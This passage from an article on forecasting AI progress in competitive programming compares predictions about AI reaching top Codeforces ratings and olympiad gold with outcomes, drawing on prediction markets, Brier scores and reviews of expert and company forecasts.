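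The testers ran the programs on their own computer and never submitted them to Codeforces. The programs gave the right answer in 10,000 small games and agreed with each other on six large ones, for which the testers had no known answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had its tools switched off in its first attempt. It wrote a command that would have checked its conjecture by brute force, but it did not produce a solution.

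## What outside forecasters expected and how prediction questions resolved

Altman and Weil were forecasting the success of their own company's models. Competitive programmers, traders on prediction sites and survey panels had no model to sell, and some wrote down in advance what would count as success. A few were as optimistic as Altman, while others expected the best humans to stay ahead for another 20 years.

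### Guesses from competitors

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, some competitors already assumed there would be a contest between people and AI. In Codeforces' *Top Comments*, one user volunteered to be the first human in the "inevitable" match. Another preferred to wait until the model entered live contests and performed at "Red" level, the colour Codeforces gives grandmasters.

In early 2025, a Codeforces user asked when AI would surpass the best competitors, such as tourist and jiangly. The earliest date anyone gave was 8 August 2025. Others said January 2026, "next year" and about 2045. The person who said 2045 expected diminishing returns and guessed that reaching the top was a thousand times harder than climbing from the lowest tier to a good amateur level.

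OpenAI's system beat both tourist and jiangly at AtCoder in July 2026, so by that measure the forecast of "next year" was right and the forecast of January 2026 was six months too early. The argument for 2045 had some support, since the announced ratings rose more slowly after o3. But a step that is a thousand times harder for a person doesn't necessarily take an AI company a thousand times as long, because the company can increase its computing power and improve its training.

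In about March 2025, Simon Skade, who writes on the forum LessWrong, estimated when an AI would reach a Codeforces rating of 4000. He put the chance at 10 percent by around December 2025, 50 percent by around September 2027 and 90 percent by around September 2036. The December 2025 outcome was very close to what Altman had said might happen.

Skade judged OpenAI's result at the ICPC World Finals "sorta equivalent" to a rating of 4000, because the system had won by a significant margin. He concluded that AI was improving faster than he had expected and that competitive programming required less general intelligence than he had thought. Someone replied that contest wins were no longer very surprising, because a computer can check programs automatically, and that AI's written proofs at the mathematical olympiad were more impressive.

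Skade probably gave up on his first forecast too soon, because it has held up well if read literally. OpenAI's system solved only one more problem than the best student team, and a team contest doesn't produce an individual rating. The highest rating a lab had announced by late 2026 was Google's 3455, which is 545 points short of 4000.

### Markets on first place at Codeforces

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on questions about the future, and the trading price serves as a joint estimate of the probability. The question *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* used the same scale as Altman. It would resolve YES if an AI lab announced and verified a rating for its model above 3985, the highest human rating on 31 December 2024, by 31 December 2025.

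The probability on Manifold was 69 percent on 9 January 2025, but only three people had traded. By the end of the month, six people had traded and the probability had fallen to 42 percent. It was back up to 68 percent in mid-April, after the OpenAI executives' statements, and down to 25 percent on 12 July. One confident trader can move such a small market a long way, so the 68 percent is weak evidence of what well-informed people believed.

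No lab announced a rating above 3985 by the deadline, so under the rule the answer is NO. A private model would have qualified, because the rule required an announcement, not a release. It is less clear what would have counted as verification, since a lab could only have simulated past contests.

Because the threshold is fixed, this question also differs from whether AI would be number one. A model rated 3850 would have been ahead of Benq, who led two 2026 rankings with 3792, but would have missed the threshold. After tourist and jiangly reached 4000 that spring, a model rated 3990 would have met the threshold with two people still ahead of it.

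In a second market, Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model at the end of 2025*, traders chose between ranges of ratings. On 12 April 2025 they gave a 72 percent chance to 4000 or more and only 3 percent to the range from 3000 to 3250. The rule explicitly allowed private models if the source was reliable. In 2026 ByteDance published a measured rating of 3148 for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released by the deadline. It is unclear from the rule whether a late measurement counts, but the forecast of 4000 or more was wrong either way.

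The two April prices were also hard to reconcile. Every rating of 4000 or more is above 3985, so passing 3985 must be at least as likely as reaching 4000, yet traders priced it four points lower. The verification requirement or the small number of traders might explain the difference.

A third Manifold question came closest to Altman's wording. Accrue's *Mr Beastly*, a list of one user's markets, gives it as "AI is #1 competitive coder in CodeForces by EOY2025?" It attracted 47 traders, and the list shows it as resolved, with a probability of 4 percent, which suggests the answer was NO.

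In *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, RyanBeck (2024) had set an easier test a year earlier, which required an AI to win only one contest. The 489 forecasters on Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts without betting, gave that about a 1 percent chance, and the question resolved NO.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. If p is the probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

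(p − o)²

and lower is better. For the 68 percent on a superhuman rating, the two possible scores are

(0.68 − 1)² ≈ 0.10 if a model passes 3985 in time

(0.68 − 0)² ≈ 0.46 if none does

A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Since no model passed 3985, the April price scores 0.46, much worse than a 50 percent forecast. The July price of 25 percent scores 0.06, though traders had seen half the year's results by then. Skade's forecast of 10 percent, for the slightly higher threshold of 4000, scores 0.01.

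For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports an average of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The best language model in that test, GPT-4.5, averaged 0.101. Those averages cover many questions, and a single score says little about a forecaster's skill. If the true chance in April had been 68 percent, a trader who said so would still have had about a one-in-three chance of scoring 0.46. Over many such questions, that trader would have averaged

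0.68 × 0.10 + 0.32 × 0.46 ≈ 0.22

Nobody can score Altman's forecast this way, because "maybe" doesn't specify a probability. If he meant 20 percent, he would get 0.04 if the event didn't happen and 0.64 if it did. If he meant 70 percent, the scores would be 0.49 and 0.09. He also didn't say what would count as "number one", so people can disagree about whether the event happened (o) as well as how likely he thought it was (p).

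### One gold medal under three rules

In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict when an AI would win gold at the informatics olympiad. They jointly estimated 28 November 2025, but the question resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier and, by coincidence, the day Altman spoke in Tokyo.

The evidence that February was OpenAI's paper on o3, which reported a gold-level score on the previous summer's olympiad problems. No olympiad took place that month. A linked question, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, resolved YES on 18 April on the same evidence. A commenter complained that nobody on the site had noticed the result until then.

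Manifold's rules allowed the AI no more time than a human contestant, no internet access and no earlier sight of the problems, and it had to attempt the most recent olympiad. It didn't have to compete while the olympiad was taking place. The 2024 contest was still the most recent one in February 2025, so a test in OpenAI's own offices could count. The case for counting it is weakest on the time limit, because no organiser was there to enforce it.

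If the rules had also required the attempt to take place during the olympiad, OpenAI's online run in the summer of 2025 would have been the first to qualify. Manifold's question would still have resolved YES, but the Metaculus date would have been about six months later. If the rules had required the organisers to supervise the run as well, OpenAI's 2025 score would not have counted either, and Manifold's question would have resolved NO unless the one unnamed company that competed on site that year reached gold.

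The difference is even larger for Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?*, which resolves to the percentage of people on Codeforces whom the best AI outranks. The AI must be a fully automated agent that reads problems and submits programs through the site, and it may use at most $80 of resources per contest, so that a company can't win by brute force. When a trader asked whether old problems would count, the reply was that ideally only real participation should. In June 2025 the question's creator added that if no such agent could be found, the answer would be 0 percent. OpenAI had put o3 in the 99.8th percentile based on a simulated contest, so the answer for that model could be nearly 100 percent or 0 depending on whether such a contest counted.

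Manifold's *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks* set a lower bar. A model only had to match o3's Codeforces rating of 2727 and its results on two other tests, using no more than a million tokens per question on average. The question resolved YES on 27 December, apparently in 2025, which would be two years before its deadline.

The choice of problems also matters. RyanBeck's Metaculus question *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) concerns coding problems solved on the first try. In July 2025 its 140 forecasters had a median date of 5 April 2027 and gave a 25% chance of a date after November 2029. By October the median had slipped to 26 May 2027, even though OpenAI's systems had reached gold level at the IOI and solved every ICPC problem between those dates.

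The forecasters had some reason not to react, because those systems generated candidate programs and then selected which ones to submit, and that may not count as solving a problem at the first try. But "competition-level" covers a wide range of difficulty. With one program per problem, GLM 5.2 scored above 80 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro but well below that on the 2025 ICPC problems.

### Were the outsiders too slow?

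The Manifold traders were too optimistic about Codeforces, but a panel of experts was too pessimistic about another benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI scientists, economists and others surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025 predicted the best score on the benchmark's hard tier. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent just after the survey closed, five years ahead of that forecast.

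The miss was smaller than it sounds, because the set was small. According to a reader's comment on the survey, it had only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five of them. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 added two to the number of problems that at least one model had solved. The question also used the best result on any of the benchmark's changing problem sets, so luck could raise the score. A model that solves 15 percent of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about 6 percent of the time, and each new set gives it another chance.

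Still, the experts expected slower progress than occurred. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also took part in the panel, offers a plausible explanation in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent, because each is a doubling. From one problem out of 15, or about 7 percent, the experts' forecast for 2026 required one doubling, and their forecast for 2030 a little over two.

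Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23 percent, well above the panel's average. He says the best score had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. That is higher than the institute's 33 percent and may come from a different set of problems. Both figures are far above what most of the panel expected.

Outside forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40 percent predicted, 40.7 actual). It was too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software (88 percent predicted, 80.9 actual), and too low on a cybersecurity test. But half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic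 about AI than the public.

### Company leaders and their deadlines

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and that AI experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule of thumb was that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

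Altman's forecast fits that rule. He allowed just under 11 months, so the rule gives a range of 11 to 33 months, or from the end of 2025 to October 2027. OpenAI won both AtCoder finals about 17 months after the Tokyo talk. If those wins count as reaching number one, OpenAI took 1.6 times as long as Altman had suggested.

A separate estimate gives a similar answer. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario *AI 2027*, which depicts very rapid progress, with what had happened. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to 75 percent. If contest skill had also advanced at 65 or 75 percent of the pace Altman expected, his 331 days would have become 509 or 441, and first place would have come in late June or late April 2026.

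That agreement is weak evidence, because Todd's range is so wide that a forecast could be almost two years late and still fit it, and because he worked out the rule after seeing the results. He had also argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in showing that optimists were right.

*2025 in AI predictions* concludes that most of the predictions it gathered about 2025 overestimated AI. It rates Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code as false "in the relevant sense", and Musk's forecast that AI would surpass any single human as mostly false. It also acknowledges a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to be optimists.

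The two reviews conflict less than they seem to because they use different standards. The collection counts a prediction as false if it misses its deadline, even by a few months, while Todd considers how far off it was. For example, the collection includes Aidan McLau's prediction, made with 60 percent confidence, that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so the prediction received a Brier score of 0.36. But in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems that AI had found. Todd contrasts this with a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for a result of that kind was about 2054.
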